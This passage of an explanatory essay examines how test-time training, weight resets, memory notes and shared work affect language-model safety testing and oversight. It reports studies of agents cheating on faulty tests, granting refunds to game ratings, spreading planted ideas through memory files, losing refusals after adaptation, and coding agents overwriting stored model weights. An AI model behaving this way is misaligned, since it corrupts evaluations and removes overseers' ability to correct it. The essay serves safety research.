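D_i = PPL(t_i | q_i; θ0) − PPL(t_i | q_i; θ')

PPL stands for perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text a low probability. A positive D_i means that adaptation made the harmful answer more likely. The detector divides the average of the 100 differences by their standard deviation and flags the adaptation if the result is above a threshold set separately for each model. In a system with resets, θ0 never changes, so the company would need to calculate the first term only once.

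On four models, the detector caught every hostile adaptation in the test and wrongly flagged at most 2 per cent of the harmless ones. But the test covered only one kind of hostile adaptation, and it doesn't show whether the detector would notice the weaker effect of adapting to a plain request. An attacker who knew or guessed the private list could probably avoid detection. When Feng, Qu and colleagues tried the detector on their own system with Qwen3 8B, it flagged none of the successful attacks.

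### Starting weights that need adaptation

In the experiments so far, the frozen model was a working product without adaptation. This is less true of end-to-end test-time training, in which Tandon and colleagues train the starting weights so that the model does well after it has begun to adapt.

An ordinary language model has the same weights throughout a text. If ℓ_t is the loss on token t, and the text has T tokens, training looks for starting weights W0 that make this average small:

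(1/T) Σ ℓ_t(W0)

Tandon and colleagues use a different average. In its simplest form, with one update per token, it is

(1/T) Σ ℓ_t(W_{t−1})

Here W_{t−1} is the model's weights after it has adapted to all the earlier tokens. The training program runs test-time training on each practice text, records the loss as the model adapts, and then adjusts W0 to reduce that loss. This requires calculating how a change in W0 would affect all the later updates, which means taking gradients of gradients. The loss doesn't measure how well W0 would have handled the whole text without those updates.

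In the main version of the method, the weights change about every 1,000 tokens, so W0 handles only about the first 1,000 tokens of a text that may have 128,000. Surprisingly, the model predicts even those first tokens better than an ordinary model does, although both perform the same calculation at that stage and differ only in their weights. Tandon and colleagues think this is because W0 only has to suit the batch at hand, while an ordinary model's weights have to suit everything that might come later.

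Testing this system on long texts with adaptation switched off would measure a model that nobody uses. Short tests would miss the adapted model even with adaptation switched on. Many safety benchmarks consist of requests a sentence or two long, which end long before the first update, so the answers would come from W0. These results would be correct for short conversations, but would not show how the model answers the same requests at the end of a long document. To find out, testers would have to place harmful requests after long texts of many kinds.

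Nobody knows yet how this method affects refusals. Tandon and colleagues trained models with up to three billion weights, and none had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The question may soon matter for ordinary chatbots, because researchers are also adding weight updates to already-trained language models. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes one such method.

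Training a model for how it behaves after adaptation could also make it safer. Bakman and colleagues built their fragile models by rewarding bad behaviour after the update, and a developer could use much the same method to reward refusals. Bakman and colleagues note that attackers who adjusted their methods could still get around earlier safeguards meant to survive harmful training. Making refusals survive ordinary, harmless updates should be easier, but would still need testing.

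### Testing the whole procedure

Supporters of resets can accept the objection and change what they test. Each test would start from θ0, adapt the model exactly as the deployed system does, put the question to the adapted model θ', and then reset the weights. Because resets keep this procedure the same for every task, the results would still apply to later tasks. Bakman and colleagues and Antonelli and colleagues both call for tests that include weight updates, although they don't make this argument about resets.

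The theorem does not rule out such tests, because the tester updates the model before asking the questions. If a model would fail after the updates it receives in normal use, it would also fail in the test.

Testers can also run every test twice, once with adaptation and once without, to see what adaptation adds. Feng, Qu and colleagues did this with matched conversations in which the user's messages were identical.

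Developers often use a second language model to judge whether a response is harmful, and adaptation can also make these judgments less reliable. Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 garbled responses from adapted models, many of which began as if the model were about to comply but contained nothing harmful. Their usual judge classified all 50 as unsafe. Adding a check for meaningless output solved the problem, but without it a developer might overestimate the danger of adaptation.

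Testing the whole procedure can take a lot of computation because the tester has to vary the adaptation data as well as the questions. For example, 100 documents and 500 harmful requests make 50,000 combinations. If the system adapts to the document before it sees the question, the tester can adapt once per document, save θ', and put all 500 requests to separate copies of it. At seven minutes per adaptation, the time Akyürek and colleagues needed for one puzzle, the 100 adaptations would take less than 12 hours, plus the time to generate the answers. If the system adapts to the question itself, every combination needs its own adaptation, which would take about eight months on one processor.

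### Choosing realistic test material

The tests also need inputs that resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI obtains such inputs for models that don't adapt. Researchers there take real conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and let the unreleased model write the next reply. The share of bad replies is their forecast for the new model, which they check after release by measuring the same behaviour in real use.

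Most of their forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst one for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating they call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that worked differently, rather than from changes in what users asked.

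A developer could use the same method for test-time training by leaving adaptation on during the replay. Resets make this practical because the developer can repeat an adaptation from the record of a single episode. The errors in OpenAI's forecasts suggest that the replay has to match real use closely. For a system that adapts, this means using the same learning rate, number of steps and order of data.

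### Where testing the procedure falls short

Even a faithful replay covers only the kinds of adaptation data in the sample. The fragile Llama passed after an update on maths problems and failed after one on general instructions, and a real model might have a trigger that no tester thought to include. A replay can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations in total, and aimed to detect only new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

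Developers also learn little about hostile users by replaying ordinary conversations. They can hire people to attack the whole procedure before release, but if those attacks fail, others may still work. Long agent tasks are even harder to test, because a real task can't be replayed past the point where the new model acts differently from the old one.

If users can choose the learning rate or the number of steps, the developer has many procedures to test instead of one. For example, a developer who tested Llama3 8B with one adapter step would have seen no harmful answers to the 50 requests, but with two steps the model answered 11 of them.

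## The case for keeping adaptations within limits

Resetting a coding agent's weights every evening removes anything harmful it learned that day, but also everything useful, so the agent has to relearn the company's software every morning. Some researchers who worry about models that learn in use would rather keep the learning, as long as people can limit, read and undo it.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* sets out the case for keeping adaptations within limits. It is part of a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, "Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents". The writers call updates unbounded if they can carry an agent arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested, and bounded if they can't. They also distinguish legible updates, which people can read, from inscrutable ones. Both distinctions are matters of degree. The writers think the risks are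 much more severe when updates are both unbounded and inscrutable, and they hope companies won't release such agents to the public.

Proponents of limits compare learning in use to an extra round of training on material that nobody has chosen with safety in mind. A developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour before release, but the tasks after release come from the customer's workplace. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and an agent that learns from similar rewards might change in the same way. How far it changes depends on how tightly its updates are limited.

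### Learning that people can read and undo

Text is the easiest form of learning to inspect. An agent can keep notes in ordinary files and read them at the start of later tasks while its weights stay at θ0. A person can open the files and correct or delete notes. A filter can check the notes, which contain much less than everything the agent saw. If the agent's behaviour moves too far from what the developer tested, the developer can remove the notes. The LessWrong writers are cautiously optimistic that ordinary pre-release tests will still be good enough for agents that learn this way, provided the learning is sufficiently bounded.

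The disadvantage of storing everything an agent has learned in a few text files is that the agent, or anyone else with access, can copy them and start another agent with the same habits. Learning stored in weights is harder to copy because that requires copying the weights.

When a model adapts through changes to its weights, a developer can log the data used for each update and save a copy of the model beforehand. The log doesn't show what the model learned from that data.

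Undoing one update is also awkward. Suppose the third of ten updates turns out to be harmful. Subtracting it from the weights doesn't produce the model that would have existed without it, because the system calculated the next seven updates from weights that already included it. The developer has to return to the copy saved before the third update and either redo the seven later updates or lose them. Blocking a bad update before it takes effect is easier. The LessWrong writers suggest a learning algorithm that withholds each update until a monitor has approved the output it comes from, and they don't expect this to reduce capability much.

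### A distance limit that triggers new tests

A developer could also let the model learn freely until it has moved a set distance from the last version that passed the tests. If θ* is that version and R is the limit, learning continues as long as

‖θ − θ*‖ ≤ R

When the model reaches the limit, learning stops and the developer runs the safety tests again. If the model passes, it becomes the new θ*, and if it fails, the developer restores the old θ*.

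The number of tests depends on whether the updates point in the same direction. Suppose each episode moves the weights by δ and the limit is 100δ. If all the updates point the same way, the model reaches the limit after 100 episodes, so a million episodes require 10,000 rounds of testing. If the updates point in unrelated directions, the model takes about 10,000 episodes to reach the limit, so a million episodes require about 100 rounds.

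This rule limits how far the model can move from the last tested version, so after many rounds it could still be a long way from the original model, θ0. The pass mark therefore has to stay fixed. If testers only checked that each version was nearly as good as the one before, a refusal rate could fall by one percentage point per round, from 97 to 77 per cent in 20 rounds, without any version failing.

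### Pulling the model back

A gentler method keeps part of what the model learned and discards the rest. At the end of each episode, the system moves the weights part of the way back to θ0, so the next episode starts from

θ_start = θ0 + λ(θ' − θ0)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If an episode moves the weights by at most δ, they can never be further than δ/(1 − λ) from θ0. With λ at 0.9, that limit is 10δ.

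A full reset is the case where λ is 0 and nothing carries over in the weights. When λ is 1, everything carries over and there is no limit. The choice between resetting and learning is therefore a matter of degree, at least in principle.

Partial resets also make old episodes matter less. With λ at 0.9, only about 0.5 per cent of an episode's change to the weights remains after 50 more episodes. Testers might then be able to study histories of 50 or 100 episodes instead of a million. This works only if the adaptation routine doesn't magnify small differences faster than the resets shrink them. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend looking for update rules with this property, called contraction, because they make long-term behaviour easier to predict.

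Developers could also correct the behaviour directly. Character training teaches a model to act consistently with a set of values, such as honesty. The LessWrong writers imagine giving a learning agent a little of this training each day before it returns to work. They hope that better character training will make a model's values hard to override, even when later training pushes against them. It is unclear whether daily corrections would keep up with a model that learns all day. The corrections may also become less effective as the model drifts, because they rely on the model still understanding words such as "honest" in the usual way.

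### Separate stable and changeable parts

Another option is to confine learning to one part of the model. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) compares three places to store new learning in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model with a built-in memory table of about 320 million rows of numbers. For each token, a fixed rule uses the latest two or three tokens to select 16 rows, and the model adds information from them to its calculations near the start of the network.

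Wu used three methods to teach the model word endings in seven languages, one after another, from Northern Sami to Amharic. The first changed only the table rows that the training examples used. The second kept training a single shared adapter. The third trained a new adapter for each language and merged it into the base weights before starting the next.

To measure drift, Wu gave the model the same maths and code problems before and after training and recorded its internal representation of each, the list of numbers that reaches the final layer. Drift is the size of the change divided by the size of the original:

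drift = ‖K_after − K_before‖ / ‖K_before‖

K contains the representations of all the problems in a set. The table also gives the number of maths problems the model solved and its accuracy across the seven languages at the end.

| What changed | Maths drift, first language | Maths drift, all seven | Code drift, all seven | Maths solved, of 128 | Language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | – | – | – | 71 | – |
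| Memory table | 25% | 26% | 15% | 68 | 57% |
| Shared adapter | 46% | 97% | 39% | 32 | 66% |
| Merged adapters | 45% | 64% | 35% | 94 | 69% |

With the memory table, drift levelled off after the first language because later updates largely cancelled earlier ones. With both adapter methods, drift on code kept growing, and drift on maths grew overall but less steadily. With merged adapters, drift on maths peaked at 76 per cent after five languages and then fell to 64 per cent.

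Another advantage of the table is that the model processes a text exactly as before if the text uses none of the rows that training changed. Training on all seven languages changed only 0.21 per cent of the rows in total. A developer can list those rows, save earlier versions and restore them, so the changes are reversible. But a developer can't read the changes the way they could read notes, because each row is a list of 160 numbers.

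The exact guarantee may rarely apply to a chatbot. Every training example used the same chat format, so training changed the rows for the format, and any request in that format would use them. Wu's maths and code problems didn't use the format, so drift on ordinary chat requests could be higher than 26 per cent. Wu suggests keeping the shared rows fixed.

Confining learning to the table also weakened it. After training on Northern Sami, the model got 13 of 64 test words right, compared with 31 or 32 for the adapters. Training on later languages interfered with earlier ones about as much as it did when using the shared adapter. Wu used one order of languages and one training run per method, so the exact figures might change in a repeat.

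### No agreed measure of safe distance

Wu's results are further evidence that distance from the tested model is a poor guide to harm. Merged adapters changed the representations of maths problems far more than the memory table did, yet with them the model solved 23 more problems than before. With the shared adapter it solved 39 fewer. Much of this came from changes in answer format, which the marking program often couldn't read. A drift figure doesn't show whether the model changed its format, lost skill or improved.

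None of these measurements covered refusals. Wu points out that a small weight change in a sensitive direction can do more damage than a large change in a less sensitive one. A model could therefore lose its refusals even if its weights barely change, much as Bakman and colleagues' fragile models did after one gradient step.

A developer could measure distance in behaviour instead, for example by comparing how the two versions answer a fixed set of prompts. This is closer to what matters, but it covers only the chosen prompts. Nobody has established a distance, in weights, representations or answers, below which a language model remains safe. For now, a developer can use a limit only to decide when to test again.

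### What a certificate guarantees

If distance is a poor guide, a system could test every proposed change before accepting it. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a software-writing agent designed to do this. The language model stays frozen, but the agent can change a small adapter and its harness, the surrounding software that contains its instructions, tools and step limits. In the experiments, the adapter was a set of probabilities for choosing between short pieces of advice, such as making the smallest possible change to the code, and contained no model weights.

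After each round of learning, the system adds a certificate to an audit log. The certificate records whether the system accepted a change, the measurements behind the decision and how much of an "error budget" it used.

The budget deals with a familiar statistical problem. If a system tests 20 useless changes and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Looking at the results early and stopping when they seem good makes this worse. Anytime-valid tests remain reliable however often the system looks. To cover an unlimited number of changes, Sengupta gives the k-th test an error allowance of

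δ_k = δ0 / (Z k log²(k + 1))

where δ0 is the total budget and Z, about 3.39, makes all the allowances add up to δ0. With a total of 5 per cent, the first test gets about 3.1 per cent and the tenth about 0.026 per cent.

The system tests each change to the harness by running the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculating a cautious lower estimate of the improvement. It rejects the change if this estimate falls below a set tolerance. If the statistical assumptions hold, the chance of ever accepting a change that makes the agent worse by more than the tolerance is at most δ0.

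The certificate's guarantee covers only the agent's score on software tasks, so an agent could become more willing to write malware and still pass the test. Sengupta says the guarantee is unproven for an agent that produces its own data and proposes its own changes, which is the kind of agent the system is meant for. One correction in the test depends on a constant for how strongly a change to the agent alters the data it then encounters. Sengupta sets this constant by hand because it can't be estimated reliably during use.

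The test for harness changes did not accept any. Sengupta left it out of the main experiments because a round took about 90 minutes, compared with seven for the other learning methods combined. The run with this test solved 36 of 52 software problems, and a control version with effectively the same agent solved 29, so the difference of seven was due to chance. The full system solved 34. Sengupta credits the system's learning methods with the gain of five over the control, but that gain is smaller than the difference due to chance.

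### The cost of certifying safety

A developer could apply the same budget to safety by requiring each new version to pass tests on harmful requests. To be 95 per cent confident that every accepted version fails less than 0.1 per cent of the time, the developer would need about 3,500 tests without a failure for the first version, 8,300 for the tenth and 11,900 for the hundredth. The number of tests per version grows slowly, but a hundred versions would still need roughly a million in total. With full resets, the developer could test the whole adapt-then-answer procedure once, with about 3,000 episodes, and use the result until the procedure changed.

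Running a million automated tests might be affordable for one model that all customers share, but it would be much harder to justify for thousands of separate adapters, each learning from a different customer.

### Testing how behaviour develops

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying how a system changes over time, so that developers don't have to test every version. Evaluators would run many copies through long simulated histories in a sandbox, a closed test environment. They could write the inputs themselves, use simulated users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals they would pause learning and measure what the system can do and how it tends to behave.

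The results would show how different experiences change the system. They would also provide training data for a predictive monitor, a second model that uses the system's current state and upcoming inputs to forecast its later test results. After release, the monitor could trigger a circuit-breaker that pauses learning or restores an earlier version when the forecast is bad or too uncertain.

The tests would have to cover a wide range of behaviour, because training can have unexpected side effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention that rewarding one model for a "nerdy" personality also made it talk about goblins more often.

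They warn about sensitivity to small differences, which makes weather hard to forecast, and about attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that a system settles into and rarely leaves. A system tends to settle into a nearby attractor, as a ball on a hilly landscape rolls into the nearest valley. Even if every simulated history ends in the same harmless attractor, there may be a dangerous one nearby that evaluators haven't seen, and a hostile user might find it first.

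Realistic histories are also hard to build. The LessWrong writers note that an agent may collect months of memories in which one event leads to another. Evaluators can invent a memory store of the same size, but reproducing those connections is much harder. For now, these methods are mostly a research plan. The working monitor that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite predicts how a model's behaviour changes within its context, but it doesn't predict the effects of changing the model's weights.

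### Whether written notes are enough

The safest forms of bounded learning rely on text, and some researchers doubt that text is enough. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, became an expert because its weights changed over many games. Byrnes argues that no set of notes could let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert without the years of learning in between.

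In the discussion below the post, Byrnes imagines training a language model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model won't be able to solve hard problems that go beyond the books. The ideas build on each other, so a reader can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication. A human student's brain changes while reading, but the model's weights stay the same, and its fixed number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning it can take for each token. The model can write notes for itself, but it can't follow them any better than the textbooks.

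One commenter replied that notes do get around the limit on steps, because a model can write down a conclusion and start from it next time. The commenter added that training could teach the model to write explanations it can easily use, and doubted that automating AI research would require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra. In this March 2026 exchange, Byrnes said that nobody had run the experiment.

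The two sides may be right about different kinds of work. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post by HunterJay, predicts that better notes and longer contexts will make this kind of learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027. HunterJay found that Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note while Claude ignored it, and expects models to keep getting better at ignoring such notes. The LessWrong writers think that bounded, readable updates may be enough for most learning on the job, but that the hardest research, such as work on cancer, could require unbounded changes to weights. If so, they expect companies to keep such agents mostly in-house and release fixed copies as often as they can test them.

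Byrnes's argument also applies to full resets, which leave only text to carry knowledge from one task to the next. A developer could avoid the problem by treating a whole research project as one episode and resetting the weights at the end. The model could then build up knowledge for months, but during that time it could also drift from the version the developer tested.

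## What persists after the weights are restored

Suppose a coding agent adapts to a company's software for a day and, just before the reset, saves a note that the login tests always fail and are safe to skip. The reset discards the adapted weights θ' but leaves the note. The next morning the agent starts from the original weights θ0, reads its notes and skips the tests.

The case for resetting treats the adapt-then-answer procedure as a fixed function F of everything the system receives. That is still true here, because the note is part of what the system receives. But the note also came from the system. Let u_t be what the user supplies in episode t, and m_t whatever earlier episodes have left behind. Then

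output in episode t: F(u_t, m_t)

left for the next episode: m_{t+1} = G(u_t, m_t)

F and G never change, but m_t can depend on all earlier episodes and their order, just as the weights do under persistent adaptation. A store that grows after release can also make real inputs less like the test inputs, which makes the upper limit on the failure rate from 3,000 failure-free tests less reliable. If the system also trains on its notes, a note could recreate the weight change that the reset removed.

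### Notes and memory files

An agent's written notes can weaken its refusals even if its weights never change. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of real software problems three times and condense its attempts into written strategies. They then asked it for malicious code, with and without the strategies in its context. The strategies cut refusals from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent and raised the rate of successful attacks from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Part of the drop in refusals may come from the added context, since long contexts can make models less likely to refuse.

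The change can also be sudden. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that remembered earlier customers and their ratings. Its behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds, so a tester who stopped there would have missed the change. The agent then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began using refunds to get good ratings.

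*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied text that persuades agents to pass it on. In one set-up, six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers instructed one of them to spread an idea, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI. Agents that adopted the idea wrote it into their memory files. In a second set-up, agents met briefly and lost their context between sessions, much as a reset would clear it, but the idea survived in the files they had written for themselves.

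These experiments show that such spread is possible, but not that it is common. Papadopoulos and colleagues used an automated search to find instructions that spread well. Harmful ideas generally spread less than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted the AI supremacy idea, while Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 did not. A short warning in an agent's instructions gave almost complete protection. The researchers call the risk real but currently limited.

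Instructions were less effective against the ordinary notes in Shao and colleagues' experiments. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. Erasing the notes at every reset would completely prevent them from influencing later tasks, but it would also remove what many researchers see as a safer way to learn than changing weights. A less drastic option is to let the agent read its notes but require a person or a filter to approve new ones. The developer could also run the safety tests with realistic notes already in place.

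### Shared work and effects outside the system

An agent can also commit code, send messages, create accounts and schedule programs to run later. All of this remains when its weights return to θ0, and other agents may build on it.

Shao and colleagues tested this with tools that agents write for themselves. Each of 25 cases began with a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, for which the agent might write and save a small program. A similar task followed in which a careless program could do damage, such as unpacking an archive with a file path designed to reach outside the intended folder. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of these later tasks. The saved tool was itself flawed in 34.5 per cent of the later tasks, and in another 31 per cent the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly. Only about half of the failures therefore clearly came from the earlier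 task.

Habits can spread through shared work too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, all using released models with fixed weights. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The rules forbade code written just to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. In one experiment, teammates could read each other's code from the previous round, marked as accepted if it had passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

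Those two groups may have differed in other ways, so Vaid's experiments with planted cheats are better evidence of cause. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent in GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9 to 86 per cent in GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the record still cheated.

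Vaid also tested agents on a new problem with an empty record. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Clearing the conversation therefore removed most of the effect, even when the notes were kept. Shao and colleagues' strategies did much more harm, so the danger seems to depend on what the notes contain. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that enters a shared memory or a training set would have lasting effects.

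Something similar may already have happened outside planned experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour apparently spreading among OpenAI agents through a shared message board, though it is unclear how much the board influenced them.

A developer can close this route by running the agent in a copy of the real environment and applying only the changes that a person or a separate program approves. Vaid suggests marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. At each reset, the system can also cancel scheduled programs and revoke passwords, but it cannot take back an email that someone has already read.

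### Adaptations saved for later queries

A system can carry weight changes from one task to the next while its base weights stay frozen. *Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, October 2026) presents one that trains an adapter for some queries, saves it in a library with a short description, and can load it again for later queries. The original weights, W0, stay the same on every query, but the available adapters depend on what earlier users asked, so the model that answers does too. A developer could compare W0 with the tested weights every hour and find no difference while the system's answers kept changing. In Pacchiardi and colleagues' terms, its learning is both storage-based and parameter-based, because it stores parameters.

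For each query, a controller can save the query in a pool of related material, train an adapter on a pool, load an existing adapter, or give the final answer with or without an adapter. The controller is the base model with its own adapter, which the system switches off before answering. It can choose from five training methods, including the one that Akyürek and colleagues used on visual puzzles. Some methods need only one query, but others need a pool of related ones, so the pools carry information forward, as the saved adapters do.

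Lu and Kankanhalli trained the controller in two stages. It first learned from examples of good decisions, which the researchers had collected by giving the model hints and then removing them. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward for improving on the frozen model's answer and a penalty for computation:

R = (U − U_direct) − λ(C − C_direct)

U is the score for the answer, C is the compute used, and "direct" means the frozen model answers without adaptation. λ sets how much the compute matters.

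The main test ran Qwen2.5-7B on a stream of 176 questions in eight areas, from mathematics to medicine. The library started empty. Each answer scored 1 or 0, so the utility figures below are the shares of questions each version got right. The figures are averaged over repeated runs for every version except the frozen model.

| Method | Utility |
|---|---|
| Frozen model, no adaptation | 0.256 |
| Controller with instructions but no training | 0.271 |
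| Best single training method for every query | 0.335 |
| Choice of method by similarity to past examples | 0.347 |
| Controller after learning from examples | 0.375 |
| Controller after both stages | 0.510 |

Over three runs, the full system corrected 141 answers that the frozen model got wrong and got 7 wrong that the frozen model got right, a net gain of 134. It reused a stored adapter for 100 answers, of which 61 improved and one got worse, so reuse accounts for 60 of the 134, or about 45 per cent. Most of the other 74 came from training a new adapter for the question, where the benefit comes from choosing a suitable method. Some of those adapters may have drawn on pools of earlier questions, so a system with full resets might not get all 74.

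It is also hard to say how much a reset would reduce performance on ordinary questions, because the test favoured both adaptation and reuse. Adaptation had helped in earlier trials on about 65 per cent of the questions in the full collection. In a standard set of 500 maths problems, only 7 per cent met the researchers' criterion for a large gain. For questions about passages and books, the system was given the document first and had to answer later without it, so erasing everything in between would have removed the information it needed. The most direct test of what reuse adds would be to keep the trained controller but empty the library after each question, and none of the versions in the table does this.

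The gains were smaller on other models. Utility rose by 0.136 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.142 on GLM-4 9B and 0.189 on Qwen2.5-14B, and each of these models did worse than its frozen version in at least one area.

A reset erases this learning only if it empties both the library and the pools, which companies have commercial reasons to keep. A developer could instead build a library before release, test the system with every adapter in it, and add nothing until the next release. That would preserve some reuse without letting one user's queries change another's answers.

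### Resets that leave something behind

A developer who intends to erase everything can still miss things such as the optimizer's running averages or recent text waiting for the next update. Servers also save intermediate results to avoid repeating calculations, and the developer would have to delete any that came from θ' too.

Rounding can cause a smaller error. To make an adapter run faster, a program may merge it into the base weights and subtract it afterwards. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a compact number format whose neighbouring values are 1/128 apart just above 1 and 1/256 apart just below it. Suppose a weight is exactly 1 and the adapter adds 0.003. The sum, 1.003, rounds back to 1. Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.997, which rounds to about 0.996, so the weight does not return to 1. Each error is tiny, but errors from many different adapters could build up across billions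 of weights. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the adapter separate or reloading a clean copy of θ0.

The most serious fault would be to mix up users. A server normally processes requests from many people in one batch with the same weights, which is safe because no request changes them. With test-time training, each request may have its own changing weights. Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026) point out in *RW-TTT* that simple batching can then corrupt them. For example, an update based on one person's text might end up in the weights used to answer someone else.

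Serving one request at a time avoids this but is slow. Yang and colleagues ran eight requests on one graphics processor using the in-place method of Feng, Luo and colleagues, and produced 29.5 tokens per second in total. Yang's batching system produced 274.6, more than nine times as many, so companies have a strong reason to batch requests.

The system labels each set of changing weights with its owner and a version number. It runs steps that only use the weights separately from steps that update them. Each update first produces a provisional version. If the update succeeds, that version becomes current for its owner only, and if it fails, the system goes back to the previous version.

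Yang and colleagues deliberately introduced five faults in ownership or versions, and the system handled all of them correctly. On a long-document test, its scores almost matched those of one-at-a-time processing. They accepted small numerical differences because low-precision arithmetic can change individual tokens even when nothing is wrong. This means a very small leak might go unnoticed. They did not test for leftover optimizer averages or for rounding errors from merged adapters.

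A developer can check for many of these faults by running the same episode twice, once on a freshly started server and once after an unrelated user's episode. If both runs use the same random numbers, they should produce the same θ', apart from the small differences that also appear between two fresh starts. A larger difference suggests that the reset missed something. The check should also run under heavy traffic, since batching faults may not appear when traffic is light.

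Resetting the weights keeps the deployed model fixed only if the saved copy of θ0 is intact. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), from the AI security company Irregular, reports that coding agents with write access replaced the stored model that later copies would load. The saved weights therefore need protection from the agents that run on them.

### Records that train the next base model

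A company may also save records of what the adapted models did and use them to train its next base model. Drexler's proposal to learn centrally from many copies of a system depends on something like this. The reset still restores the weights to θ0 after each task, but the adapted models influence the θ0 of the next release.

Antonelli and colleagues found that adapting to a request made models more willing to comply, whether or not the request was harmful. Resetting the weights undoes this, but if the next base model trains on the adapted models' answers, it might become permanently more willing to comply, even without adaptation.

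Shao and colleagues provide indirect evidence from models that trained on tasks and solutions they had generated themselves. All of the models became less safe, even where the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Safety declined gradually in two models that were tested every ten steps over a 200-step run. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its starting level. These models trained repeatedly on their own work, while a company would probably filter its records and mix them with other data, so the decline might be smaller.

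This kind of learning, unlike a saved note, has to pass a new round of tests before it reaches users. The developer can also train only on users' inputs and on results that someone has checked, leaving out the adapted model's own answers. Keeping a list of the episodes used to train each release would make it easier to retrain without them if a problem were found.

### Rewards that reach across episodes

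An agent might learn to use anything that passes from one episode to the next. It could leave helpful notes for later tasks, but it could also steer users towards requests that are easy to satisfy. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* proposed rewarding each episode separately, which seems to remove any reason to do this, since the agent gains nothing from making later tasks easier.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed how the incentive can return. Their experiments predate test-time training of large language models and used very simple learners. In one, a learner repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move, with these rewards:

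| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's by 1. A learner that maximizes only the current round's reward should therefore defect every time, which earns it −0.5 per round, compared with 0 for a learner that always cooperates.

The researchers used a training method that ignores future rewards, and the learners almost always defected, as intended. They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. The training method still ignored future rewards, but learners that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier moves, so they scored better and were copied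 more often.

An outer loop isn't always necessary for cooperation. Another simple learning method, also set to ignore future rewards, ended up cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Because it usually repeated its last move, it tended to get high rewards when it cooperated and low ones when it defected, so it failed to learn that defecting gave a higher reward in the current round.

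Suppose a company tries several versions of a model, resetting each one's weights perfectly after every task, and keeps the version whose customers are happiest after three months. That version might win because it solves tasks better, or because its notes or messages have gradually made customers easier to please. The resets don't prevent the second possibility, because the company chooses between versions by their results over many tasks.

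Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the benefits of one learner's actions go to another. This reduced cooperation in the game to nearly its original level in most settings. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where the outer loop had made recommendations more accurate but also changed users' interests more. A company could try something similar by assigning each new episode to a random version, so that no version regularly gets the notes or customers from its own earlier episodes.

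The stated goal of Agentic-TTT does reach across episodes, since Lu and Kankanhalli want the controller to maximise the total reward over a whole stream of queries:

maximise E[R_1 + R_2 + … + R_T]

Under this goal, it is worth training an adapter that helps only with later questions. The reinforcement learning is more limited because it scores several attempts at the current query, undoes their effects on the library, and then follows a prescribed sequence of actions to reach the next query. An attempt therefore can't earn a reward by changing what comes later, although the examples from the first stage had already taught the controller to build adapters for reuse. If a company instead let each attempt's effects persist and rewarded the total score across queries, the controller could learn to influence later queries in ways nobody had shown it.

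## How often to reset, and how much performance it gives up

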